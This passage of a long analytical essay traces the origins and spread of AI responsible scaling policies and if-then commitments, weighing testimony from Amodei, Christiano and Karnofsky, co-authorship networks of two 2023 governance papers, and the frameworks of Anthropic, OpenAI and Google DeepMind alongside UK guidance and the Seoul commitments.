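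Getting rivals to adopt similar policies was a plausible motive. ARC Evals wrote in its post that it hoped more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, which is evidence of that aim. But Amodei is the only source for the claim that Anthropic's name was deliberately kept off the design.

### An error about the announcements

Anthropic published its policy a week before ARC Evals published its post, which contradicts Amodei's account of the order. He said that Christiano announced the concept first and that Anthropic announced its own policy "within a month or two".

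He may have been thinking of something other than the post. ARC Evals had been consulting companies and others before September, and by the 26th two politicians had spoken publicly about responsible scaling. Someone already working on the policy could have thought of a presentation to those people as the announcement. The simpler explanation is that, more than a year later, he misremembered the order.

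The mistake does not look self-serving, since it credits ARC Evals with publishing first when it did not, but it does show how far his other dates can be trusted. If he was thinking of the two published documents, he was off by roughly five to ten weeks. If he had mid-November 2022 in mind for the first conversation and was off by up to ten weeks there too, the conversation took place between early September 2022 and late January 2023. That whole range is before Anthropic's March promise, but it begins a few days before Barnes's notice. His account is therefore fairly reliable in placing the conversation before the promise, and less reliable in placing it after the notice.

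### What Karnofsky and Christiano claimed for themselves

Karnofsky wrote in his 2024 paper that he had helped with the initial development of the ideas in 2023. A note adds that he worked with METR to define responsible scaling policies and to argue for them publicly. This dates his involvement to after the conversations of late 2022, and he did not claim to be the source of the original rule.

METR's acknowledgements are consistent with this. They credit Christiano with much of the design and thank Karnofsky, along with Chris Painter, only for framing and language. Karnofsky's word "define" suggests a slightly larger role, though helping to word a new policy usually involves helping to define it. Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* also supports his dates. It reports that when he left in April 2024, he described his planned work on warning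 signs and protective measures as a continuation of what he had done for about a year.

In February 2023 Karnofsky disclosed that his wife's equity in OpenAI and Anthropic gave him a conflict of interest. He has since joined Anthropic, where he works on the design of its scaling policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*. He therefore had reasons to want people to think well of scaling policies, but this bears more on his view of whether the policies work than on his account of who wrote them.

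In autumn 2023, soon after the two documents appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano to introduce the policies in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Christiano replied that he had "sort of been pushing for labs to adopt" them. He explained that in such a policy, a developer states which threats concern it, which capabilities it is measuring, and which results would show that a threat is real. The developer also states what it would do in response, and it pauses if it can't do that. Christiano said that Anthropic had written its own document, and he declined to comment on conversations with other companies.

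His answer was about promoting the policies. He did not claim to have invented them or say where the idea came from. This is a restrained description, given that both Anthropic and METR name him as the main designer, and it fits any account of the policies' origin in which he took part.

Patel also mentioned that Christiano sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which will eventually choose a majority of the company's board. ARC Evals had a testing partnership with Anthropic. The third party was therefore outside the company but had ties to it. Anthropic had good reason to speak well of Christiano's role, and he had no obvious reason to play down the company's.

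Some of these claims have support in documents from the time, while others depend on one person's memory.

| Claim | Witness | Support from a dated document |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Christiano discussed a cap on scaling in late 2022 | Amodei, 2024 | None; the promise of 8 March 2023 is compatible |
| They replaced the cap with several thresholds | Amodei, 2024 | Anthropic's policy has several levels, but does not record who proposed them |
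| They left the design to a third party to encourage adoption | Amodei, 2024 | Anthropic's policy confirms who was developing the framework, but gives no motive |
| Christiano announced the concept before Anthropic | Amodei, 2024 | Contradicted by the posts of 19 and 26 September 2023 |
| ARC was working on standards by early 2023 | Karnofsky, 2023 | His own post of 23 February 2023 |
| Karnofsky helped METR define and argue for the policies | Karnofsky, 2024 | His post of February 2023 and METR's thanks of 26 September 2023 |
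| Christiano supplied much of the design | METR, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, a week earlier |

The last claim is the best supported, because two organisations made it within a week of each other, before anyone knew whether other companies would follow. They had worked together, so their statements are not fully independent. But each gave up credit it could have claimed, which makes their statements more believable than if either had said the idea was its own.

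### The separate history of "if-then commitments"

The phrase "if-then commitments", which many people now use for the idea, came from a different group. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major AI companies to "promptly lay out if-then commitments", meaning specific safety measures that a company would take if it found specific "red-line capabilities" in its systems. They wanted the commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, and to fill the gap until regulation was in place.

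The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023) dates the paper to 24 October 2023, and TIME's report on it carries a correction of the same date. That was five weeks after Anthropic's policy and more than thirteen months after Barnes's notice. Christiano, Karnofsky and Barnes are not among the paper's 24 authors.

In their reference list, Bengio and colleagues recorded visiting several web pages on 15 September and one on 16 October. They had therefore begun work at least four days before Anthropic's policy took effect, and they were still revising after ARC Evals' post. They could have written the sentence on if-then commitments early or late in that period. It may be a response to the two documents, or they may have reached the same proposal before reading them.

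Bengio and colleagues cited nobody for the phrase in October 2023. They added a reference in their November revision, but attached it to "red-line capabilities". They cited the same work elsewhere for the need to test models for hazardous capabilities, so the reference supports the "if", while the conditional promise has no source. The revision also cites ARC Evals' report on self-replicating agents, in a sentence about AI systems copying themselves across servers. Bengio and colleagues evidently knew ARC Evals' research by then, but their citations don't show whether they took the idea of the commitments from it.

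The term "red line" is no better as evidence of where the idea came from. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter had used it for the same purpose in July, but diplomats and journalists had long used it to mean a limit that must not be crossed.

Karnofsky defined the phrase most fully in his September 2024 paper, which has it in the title. He wrote that institutions had generally used different terms for similar ideas since his work with METR. He wanted a general name for commitments that companies could make voluntarily and regulators could enforce, whereas ARC Evals and Anthropic used "responsible scaling policy" for a company's own document.

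Karnofsky names METR in the note on his own role but does not explain where the new term came from. He could have taken it from Bengio and colleagues, whose paper had been public for almost eleven months, or chosen it himself, since "if-then" is the ordinary name for a conditional in logic and programming. Dating the idea by a search for the phrase would put its start in October 2023 and miss three earlier events: Barnes's notice, Anthropic's promise and the first policy.

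## Shared authors on two papers of 2023

Between Anthropic's promise of March 2023 and its policy of September, researchers from companies, think tanks and universities published two long proposals for acting on the results of dangerous-capability tests. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, whose first author is Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, appeared in May. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) followed in July and set out what governments could require of developers. Seven people are authors of both papers. This overlap is easy to count, but it may not show that an idea passed between organisations.

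### What the papers proposed

The May paper concerns harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption. It calls for developers to test whether a model could cause such harm and whether it is inclined to. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, help with weapons and the ability to spread itself to other computers. Under its proposal, a model would count as highly dangerous if it were capable enough to cause extreme harm when misused or when pursuing the wrong goals. To deploy such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model would behave as intended.

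This is a loose conditional rule, because the authors did not say how good a model would have to be at, for example, hacking. They were more specific about procedure. A developer would test weaker models before a large training run, try to forecast what the new model would be able to do, and repeat the tests at regular intervals during training. Sufficiently worrying results would be a reason to delay or pause the run. The developer could then study the cause, change the training method or train a smaller model. The authors mention capability thresholds mainly in a proposal that developers tell one another when a model has passed certain ones.

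Anderljung and colleagues wrote about regulating frontier AI models, which they defined as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They wrote that governments would need a process for setting safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing, and a means of enforcement, possibly including licences. Their proposed standards include a protocol that ties each level of assessed risk to a rule about deployment.

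| Assessed risk | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on sharing the weights, and close monitoring for perhaps 12 months |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Assistant that helps develop vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them | Strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
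| Severe risks that the developer cannot confidently reduce | Assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No deployment; protection from theft, and possibly deletion |

This protocol is closer to an if-then commitment than anything in the May paper, and it appeared two months before Anthropic's policy. But its trigger is a judgement about overall risk, and the authors left the exact boundaries to regulators. An appendix suggests 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold for deciding which models the rules cover.

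Anthropic's policy has two details in common with these proposals. Like the May paper, it measures catastrophic damage in hundreds of billions of dollars, although it refers to thousands of deaths rather than tens of thousands. It also spaces its tests by growth in computation adjusted for better algorithms, a measure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested for preventing large jumps in capability between models. Neither detail is distinctive enough to show borrowing. Hundreds of billions is a round number, and anybody who tracks AI progress by computation would naturally adjust for better algorithms. The direction of any influence is also unclear, since Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the May paper.

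### The authors and their employers

Twenty-one people wrote the May paper and 24 the July paper. The table counts each person under the first employer on the title page.

| Type of employer | May paper | July paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | 13 | 7 |
| Evaluator | 1 | 0 |
| Think tank or other non-profit | 3 | 9 |
| University | 4 | 6 |
| Law firm | 0 | 2 |
| Government | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 24 |

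Ten of the 13 company authors on the May paper worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Paul Christiano represented the evaluator, the Alignment Research Center. On the July paper, Gillian Hadfield listed the University of Toronto first and OpenAI last, and Yonadav Shavit listed Harvard but did the work while contracting for OpenAI. Counting everyone with a declared tie to a company would raise the July total from seven to nine.

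The seven people on both papers are Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Shahar Avin of Cambridge, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Noam Kolt of Toronto, Jade Leung of OpenAI, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. To express the overlap as a share of all the authors, one must avoid counting these seven twice:

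distinct authors = 21 + 24 − 7 = 38

overlap = 7 / 38 ≈ 18%

This figure understates the connection between the two groups. The May paper acknowledges four July authors (Joslyn Barnhart, Miles Brundage, Eric Horvitz and Jonas Schuett), and the July paper acknowledges four May authors (Clark, Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel and Shevlane). Together with the seven shared authors, this means that 15 of the 38 authors (39%) had some documented part in both papers. The overlap is larger still among the six people whom Anderljung and colleagues marked as significant contributors, three of whom (Anderljung, Leung and Whittlestone) also co-wrote the May paper.

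The May byline shows that by that month people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center had put their names to one account of how test results should affect training and deployment. Any of these organisations that later adopted such a policy can hardly have arrived at the general idea without knowing that the others were considering it. The acknowledgements also mention a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability tests in February 2023, with Leung as one of three organisers. This is a dated record of her involvement, about ten months after she was, according to later recollections, proposing such tests at OpenAI.

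### Turning authors into organisations

Researchers often draw such overlaps as a network, linking people who have written a paper together. To get a network of organisations, they replace each person with their employer and link two organisations when somebody from each appears on the same paper.

Long author lists inflate the number of links in a co-authorship network because a paper with n authors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A paper with three authors produces 3 links, while the May paper, with 21, produces 210. *A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication* (2013) uses the simplest method, giving every pair on a paper a link of weight 1 however many authors there are. This method produced nearly five million links among about 660,000 authors.

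The title pages of the two 2023 papers list 27 different affiliations, which could form 351 pairs. The May paper links 66 pairs and the July paper 231, with 21 pairs appearing in both, so together they link 276 pairs, or 79% of those possible. A map of these organisations would show dense collaboration, but every link would come from just two papers.

One remedy is to give each link less weight when a paper has more authors. *What holds AI safety together*, a study posted online by social science PhD students, divides each link's weight by the square root of n − 1, where n is the paper's number of authors. Dividing by n − 1 would be a stronger correction, because each author's links from a paper would then add up to the same total weight however many authors it has.

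| Authors on the paper | Total weight, no correction | Divided by √(n − 1) | Divided by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 21 (May) | 210 | 47.0 | 10.5 |
| 24 (July) | 276 | 57.5 | 12.0 |

With no correction, the May paper counts 70 times as much as a paper by three people. The square-root correction reduces this to about 22 times, and the stronger correction reduces it to 7 times.

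The students used a different formula for organisations, ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each. On the May paper, Google DeepMind's ten authors and the Alignment Research Center's one produce a link of ln 11, or 2.4. Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, with one author each, get ln 2, or 0.7. Because the formula counts only authors and not other kinds of collaboration, it makes the link with Google DeepMind more than three times as strong, although it was Anthropic that credited Christiano and ARC Evals with the framework for its policy.

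A stricter approach ignores occasional partnerships. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a network that links two institutions only if they share more than five papers. Under that rule, the May and July papers alone would create no links. The rule would also exclude an important collaboration if it produced only one paper.

### What studies of the whole field have found

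*What holds AI safety together* covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand, starting from well-known works and checking their list against four expert reading lists. More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. Fewer than 10% list more than one affiliation across the papers, but these people make up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them changed sector in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each published more papers than any other institution outside the three, but ranked well below the leading universities in a measure of how well connected an institution's partners are.

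Readers of the study objected that 200 papers was too few. One estimated that adding the papers listed by several research organisations and fellowship programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. The students accepted that the programmes' work may also make universities look more central than they are, because the programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. They said they were studying collaboration, not influence, so their results are evidence that people in the field could easily have exchanged ideas, but not that they took ideas from one another.

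The connections are sparser beyond AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select papers on safety (associated with control and catastrophic risk) and ethics (associated with fairness and present harms). They built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers. About 83% of the links joined authors in the same category. A path of five steps or fewer connected a safety author to an ethics author in only 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

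In the study's other headline result, the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller took this as a sign that the fields depend on a few brokers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few very well-connected people, whichever field they belong to. The sample also leaves out preprints, the form in which both 2023 papers circulated. The study could therefore miss the collaborations that matter most for the history of thresholds, even if it describes the field accurately.

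Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared papers by content instead of authorship. They collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. They argued that fields that work side by side without really engaging may rediscover each other's concepts without citing them. That is a reason to look for sources of threshold-based governance outside the safety network. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to one when they placed their proposed risk assessments in a long tradition in AI ethics of disclosing the features of models that bear on risk.

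### What a byline records

A paper may list some authors because somebody wanted their support. In Anthropic's filmed conversation of 2024, a co-founder recalled how this worked for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose six authors included Dario Amodei and Christiano. Few researchers took the subject seriously at the time. The aim was to collect problems that people would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to recruit credible authors from different institutions. The co-founder remembered talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. In hindsight, the co-founder thought the choice of problems had not held up well but the paper had been important as a "consensus-building exercise".

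By this account, the paper drew on existing ideas, and its byline showed that respected people considered them worth pursuing, so the byline is not a list of inventors. Only one person gave this account, eight years later, but there is little reason to doubt it, since that person claimed less originality for the paper than readers might have assumed.

The two 2023 papers may have served a similar purpose. Both have authors from universities and from several competing companies. In AI research generally, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that academics and company researchers write together far less often than they would if authors were mixed at random. This makes it more likely that somebody deliberately brought each group together, although a subject that needs expertise in both law and machine learning would also attract a mixed group.

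Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a listed author could have contributed by writing, editing or research, or by giving detailed feedback or attending a workshop on a draft. Being listed did not mean that an author endorsed every claim, or that the author's employer endorsed the paper. The authors openly disagreed on at least one basic matter, the definition of frontier AI. Some would have preferred to define it by whether a developer is pushing the limits of what AI can do, without first judging whether the model might be dangerous.

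Of the seven shared authors, Anderljung, Leung and Whittlestone were among the main contributors to the July paper and could have brought ideas from the May paper. The title page does not show that Avin, Ho, Kolt and Siddarth contributed as much, and any of them may only have commented on a draft. Their names are better evidence that they knew of the proposals than that they supplied them.

### Influence and prior agreement

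Suppose two researchers write a paper together and both later support capability thresholds. One may have persuaded the other, or they may have worked together because they already agreed. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that data on people's connections, what they did and when they did it generally cannot separate these explanations.

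They illustrated the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. Or the two may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the taste for thrills behind it may also have made them jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing. Restraining Joey would make Ian less likely to jump only in the first case, but an observer would see the same two jumps in all three.

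The formal argument uses three variables: a person's underlying outlook (X), which nobody has measured, the existence of a tie between two people (A), and what each of them does (Y). Suppose Joey and Ian have a tie. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his outlook. Because people with similar outlooks form ties, Joey's outlook is also a clue to Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. Taking account of Ian's own past behaviour does not solve the problem, because it is only an imperfect guide to his outlook.

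A one-way tie does not by itself show the direction of influence. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence would be expected to run mainly from Joey to Ian. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and found that this asymmetry could still appear when the people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them. One-way acknowledgements and citations have the same weakness. Prominent researchers attract more of both, and they may also be the first to publish a view that their colleagues already hold.

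There is direct evidence of prior agreement among the 2023 co-authors. The May paper recommends that governments track dangerous capabilities, and cites a 2021 work by Whittlestone and Clark, two of its authors. The wider field also largely favoured acting on test results. Anderljung and colleagues cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed at least somewhat that leading laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In a group like that, almost any two co-authors would have agreed on the general idea before they met.

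The shared authors are weak evidence of influence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an overlap this large had a probability of 0.6 if the May authors had persuaded the July authors, and 0.5 if people who already agreed had simply kept working together. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability of influence to about 55%.

The same problem affects the opposite explanation. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people of two social types, who mostly had ties within their own type and started with a random choice between two options. Each person then occasionally copied a neighbour. Eventually one choice became common in one type and rare in the other, although type had no effect on what anybody preferred. Similarly, if researchers who worry about catastrophic risk mostly support thresholds, the idea may have spread by copying within a close group, rather than the worry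 leading each of them to it independently.

Shalizi and Thomas described ways to make progress. The most direct is to measure the outlook that brought people together. Here, that would mean comparing what each author wrote about testing before they began to collaborate, which for Whittlestone and Clark means before 2021. Another method, which Shalizi and Thomas credit to Elwert and Christakis, adds a third person who resembles the supposed source but could not have influenced the borrower. If the borrower's views match the source's much more closely than they match the third person's, the difference is probably due to influence. A historian could compare Leung's co-authors with researchers of similar background who had no contact with her before July 2023.

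### Moves from these papers into government

None of the 38 authors listed a government employer on either title page. If one of them later joined a government AI institute, that move could have brought thresholds into official policy only if it came before the policy was published. The US executive order with its compute threshold and the UK guidance with its risk thresholds both appeared in October 2023, three months after the July paper. An author who joined either government after that month did not write this language as an official.

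Such an author could still have influenced the text from outside. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the United States and the United Kingdom would be natural leaders in adopting their approach, so they clearly hoped officials would read the paper. But a job that began later would not be evidence of that influence.

An author's move into government after October 2023 could also easily be a result of the policy. A government that has already decided to test models against thresholds needs people who know how to do it, and these authors were among the few who had written about it in detail. An author who joined before October is more likely to have brought the idea into government, provided that the first drafts with threshold language date from after the move. Even a later appointment could affect how a government revised its thresholds or put them into practice.

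## Company frameworks after Anthropic's, and the part of the UK government and the Seoul summit

Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that its scaling policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. In a post introducing the policy's third version, it wrote that both companies had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of its 2023 announcement. Anthropic also conceded in the post that its thresholds had done little to produce agreement about AI risks and that governments had acted slowly. These admissions make its account more credible, though it was judging its own influence more than two years later.

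Anthropic already stated this aim when it announced the policy in September 2023, saying it hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration" to policymakers, non-profits and other companies. It also credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework, so it claims only to have set an example.

### Three months and eight months

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated 18 December, 90 days after Anthropic's policy took effect. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version on 17 May 2024, 241 days, or almost eight months, after Anthropic's. "A few months" describes the first interval well and the second rather loosely. Google DeepMind also did not expect its framework to be working until early 2025.

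OpenAI had started work on its Preparedness Framework well before December. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises an update that OpenAI wrote for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The update is dated 26 October 2023, 37 days after Anthropic's policy, and describes the framework as in development. A company could decide to develop a framework in five weeks, particularly with a published example to work from. But OpenAI staff had been discussing dangerous-capability tests since 2022, and if there were an internal draft from before 19 September, it would show that the project did not begin as a response to Anthropic.

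In its submission to the summit, OpenAI said it used the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy" instead of "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's capabilities can increase dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. Anthropic had already defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements, so the disagreement was about the word.

OpenAI explained why its document had a different name from a responsible scaling policy, so it evidently regarded the two as the same kind of thing and knew the concept by late October. The explanation doesn't show whether OpenAI had learned of the concept from Anthropic or ARC Evals, which both used the name "responsible scaling policy", or from British officials, who used a variant of it.

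### What the two companies cited

In December, OpenAI acknowledged other organizations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. It linked the phrase "Responsible Scaling Policies" to ARC Evals' post of 26 September, not to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI also presented its framework as a way to meet the voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023, and linked twice to Sam Altman's February 2023 essay.

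Taken literally, these citations favour ARC Evals over Anthropic. *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, likewise calls OpenAI's document "structurally similar" to ARC Evals' outline. But OpenAI thanked organizations, in the plural, for publishing policies, and Anthropic was the only developer that had published one, while ARC Evals had described what a policy should contain.

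The missing citation also fits Dario Amodei's later recollection that Anthropic had left the design to a third party to make it easier for competitors to adopt. If he is right, a competitor that cited ARC Evals and left out Anthropic was doing what Anthropic had hoped for, so the omission is poor evidence that Anthropic's example had no effect. OpenAI was still crediting METR in 2026, when it stated in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on its legal duties, that its approach draws on the proposal for responsible scaling policies "first introduced by METR".

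Google DeepMind cited more sources for its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it described as informed by a broader conversation on "Responsible Capability Scaling", the UK government's term. A footnote lists the UK government's guidance, METR's post, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, and the acknowledgements thank METR for its expertise.

Google DeepMind also had its own sources. Lewis Ho, who helped develop the framework, had co-written both of the 2023 papers on testing and regulation, and the framework's acknowledgements include Toby Shevlane, first author of the May paper. The company called its tests "early warning evaluations" and linked to its summary of that paper, *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, which it had published almost four months before Anthropic's policy.

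### The first versions compared

All three companies set capability levels, test for them and make further progress depend on safeguards. Karnofsky compared the frameworks in 2024 and found that they differed in terminology and detail but overlapped significantly with his own example of an if-then commitment.

| Feature | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
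|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks; autonomy and self-replication | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; AI research |
| Levels | One scale for the whole model, defined up to ASL-3 | Low, medium, high and critical in each category | Seven "critical capability levels" across four categories |
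| Testing interval | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Every rise of more than twofold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Safety buffer | Tests trigger a sixfold rise before the dangerous level | No figure, but a forecast of reaching a level counts | Tests trigger a sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning, before the level |
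| Pause clause | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", after safeguards | Put work on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests |

OpenAI's scoring differs most from Anthropic's. Anthropic assigns a model to a level and specifies safeguards for that level. OpenAI scores the model twice, before and after safeguards, and mostly leaves open which safeguards to use. OpenAI can still release a model that scores "high" on cyberattacks if safeguards bring the second score down to "medium". The first score determines how well OpenAI must protect the model from theft.

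The pause clauses differ in how much discretion they leave the companies. Anthropic plainly commits to pausing. OpenAI has similar limits but describes a pause as a "last resort", exempts work that makes the model safer, and leaves the final decision to its chief executive unless the board overrules it. Google DeepMind can respond to a missed safeguard by designing better tests instead of stopping, as long as no model reaches a critical level without adequate security.

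Self-replication appears in all three frameworks. Anthropic's ASL-3 begins at early signs of it in the laboratory. OpenAI reserves its highest level for a model that can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild", and Google DeepMind's autonomy level describes a model that acquires resources and runs copies of itself on rented hardware. ARC had been testing for self-replication since 2022, whereas a concern about biological weapons could have come from almost anywhere. OpenAI also lists "autonomous replication, adaptation" among the risks it covers, which is nearly the name ARC Evals had used in its technical report. This part of the three companies' policies probably came from ARC Evals, regardless of who set the example of publishing such a policy.

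Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies match most closely where they separate the risks of possessing a model from the risks of using it. Anthropic's policy divides the risks into "containment risks", from merely possessing a model, and "deployment risks", from "active use". Three months later, OpenAI divided its safeguards into "containment measures", for risks related to possessing a model, and "deployment mitigations", for risks from "active use". The distinction is natural, and ARC Evals made it too, but two companies working separately are unlikely to have chosen both labels and nearly the same definitions. Somebody at OpenAI had probably read Anthropic's policy, or a draft that both companies used.

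### Fourfold, twofold and sixfold

The testing intervals look like promising evidence of a common source, because all three companies measure them in "effective compute". Google DeepMind defines this as a measure combining computation, model size, data and better algorithms, and estimates that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. Over a 64-fold rise, Anthropic's fourfold interval would require three rounds of tests, OpenAI's twofold interval six, and Google DeepMind's sixfold interval two.

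OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's number. It may have wanted a stricter interval than its competitor's, or it may have settled on doubling without considering Anthropic's figure. The shared measure is also weak evidence of borrowing, because OpenAI could have found it in a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which suggested spacing tests by computation adjusted for better algorithms. Jade Leung of OpenAI was one of the paper's main contributors.

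Google DeepMind's numbers are closer to Anthropic's. Both companies chose a sixfold buffer, and both added a three-month limit to catch improvements that need little computation. Three months is a common interval, but six is an unusual factor in a field where powers of two or ten are more typical. Google DeepMind had certainly seen Anthropic's policy, which it had cited. The matching figures suggest that it also used the policy when designing its tests, unless METR, which had advised both companies, recommended the figures.

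Google DeepMind kept only some of Anthropic's caution. Under Anthropic's rule, a model that narrowly avoids triggering the warning at one test still has a margin of 1.5 at the next. Under Google DeepMind's rule, such a model can grow sixfold before the next tests, so the margin is 6 / 6 = 1, and the model could be at the dangerous level when they begin.

### The UK government's request and guidance

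The main rival explanation for the spread of these policies is that the UK government prompted it. The government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit it held on 1 and 2 November 2023. In October it published guidance on what such policies should contain, and one section of the guidance covered "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI wrote its October update for this summit.

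In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues counted 27 recommended practices in that section and compared Anthropic's policy with the seven they considered most important. One of the seven is to proceed with development or deployment only if certain safeguards are in place, which is close to an if-then commitment. Another is to prepare to pause training runs or reduce access to models already in use. The researchers judged that Anthropic did well on many of the practices and urged other companies to adopt its pause commitment.

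Anthropic published its policy before the guidance came out, so officials could have drawn on it or on ARC Evals' post, which would explain why the guidance fits the policy well. They had certainly heard of the idea, since the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had already spoken about it in public. The British term adds only the word "capability", which happens to avoid OpenAI's objection that capabilities can grow without scale.

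The guidance also contains practices that Anthropic's policy lacked, and these help to show which source a company used. A company that worked mainly from the guidance should have reproduced some of them, whereas one that worked only from Anthropic's policy would have had less reason to.

One such practice is to inform the government when a model crosses a risk threshold. As Anderson-Samways and colleagues pointed out, Anthropic had planned to consult governments only in an emergency, when a bad actor was building a dangerously capable model. Google DeepMind wrote that it was exploring policies on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached a test threshold, which was a tentative version of the British practice. The first version of OpenAI's framework contained no such plan.

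The guidance also recommends outside verification. Anthropic planned outside checks of its test results only from ASL-4 onwards, while OpenAI promised audits by independent third parties to reproduce its results or review its methods. OpenAI's promise is closer to the guidance than to Anthropic's policy, but outside audits were a common proposal by 2023, so OpenAI could have taken the idea from elsewhere.

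OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, defined their levels by what a model can do and set no numerical limits on risk. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought the guidance called for such limits. They noted that other industries cap the frequency of accidents that kill at least 1,000 people at somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion per year. Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse was the point at which AI adds as much risk in a field as already exists without it. For biological catastrophes, Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited an existing risk of about one in 100 per year, which is 100 times the highest of those limits.

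Google DeepMind thus combined British vocabulary and one British practice with a testing schedule much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's framework shows weaker signs of the guidance's influence. The UK government's role explains the timing of both frameworks better than their content, because officials had given the companies a date by which to have something to publish.

### The Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. A company could define its thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of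 risk or by other factors.

The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own numbers and tests, so no detail in them is distinctive enough to trace to a single policy. Their general form, a threshold followed by safeguards and then a refusal to proceed, already appeared in the company frameworks. METR noted in August 2024 that three of the sixteen signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before signing. Anyone drafting the commitments could have read those policies.

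Google DeepMind published too early to have been responding to the signed text, but it probably knew what it was about to promise, since companies usually see drafts of such a document before signing. The next deadline may have similarly influenced the company's revised framework. Karnofsky recorded that the signatories intended to have frameworks in place by the following summit, in France. That summit opened on 10 February 2025, and AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* dates the revision to 4 February.

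Only two companies followed Anthropic in the eight months before Seoul. By December 2025, about nineteen months after the summit, nine more had published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's list. The pace roughly doubled, from one policy every four months to one every two. Signing a pledge with a deadline explains most of the later policies better than Anthropic's example does. Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly if its policy helped shape the pledge, but in 2026 it named only OpenAI and Google DeepMind as adopters.

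### Imitation and parallel response

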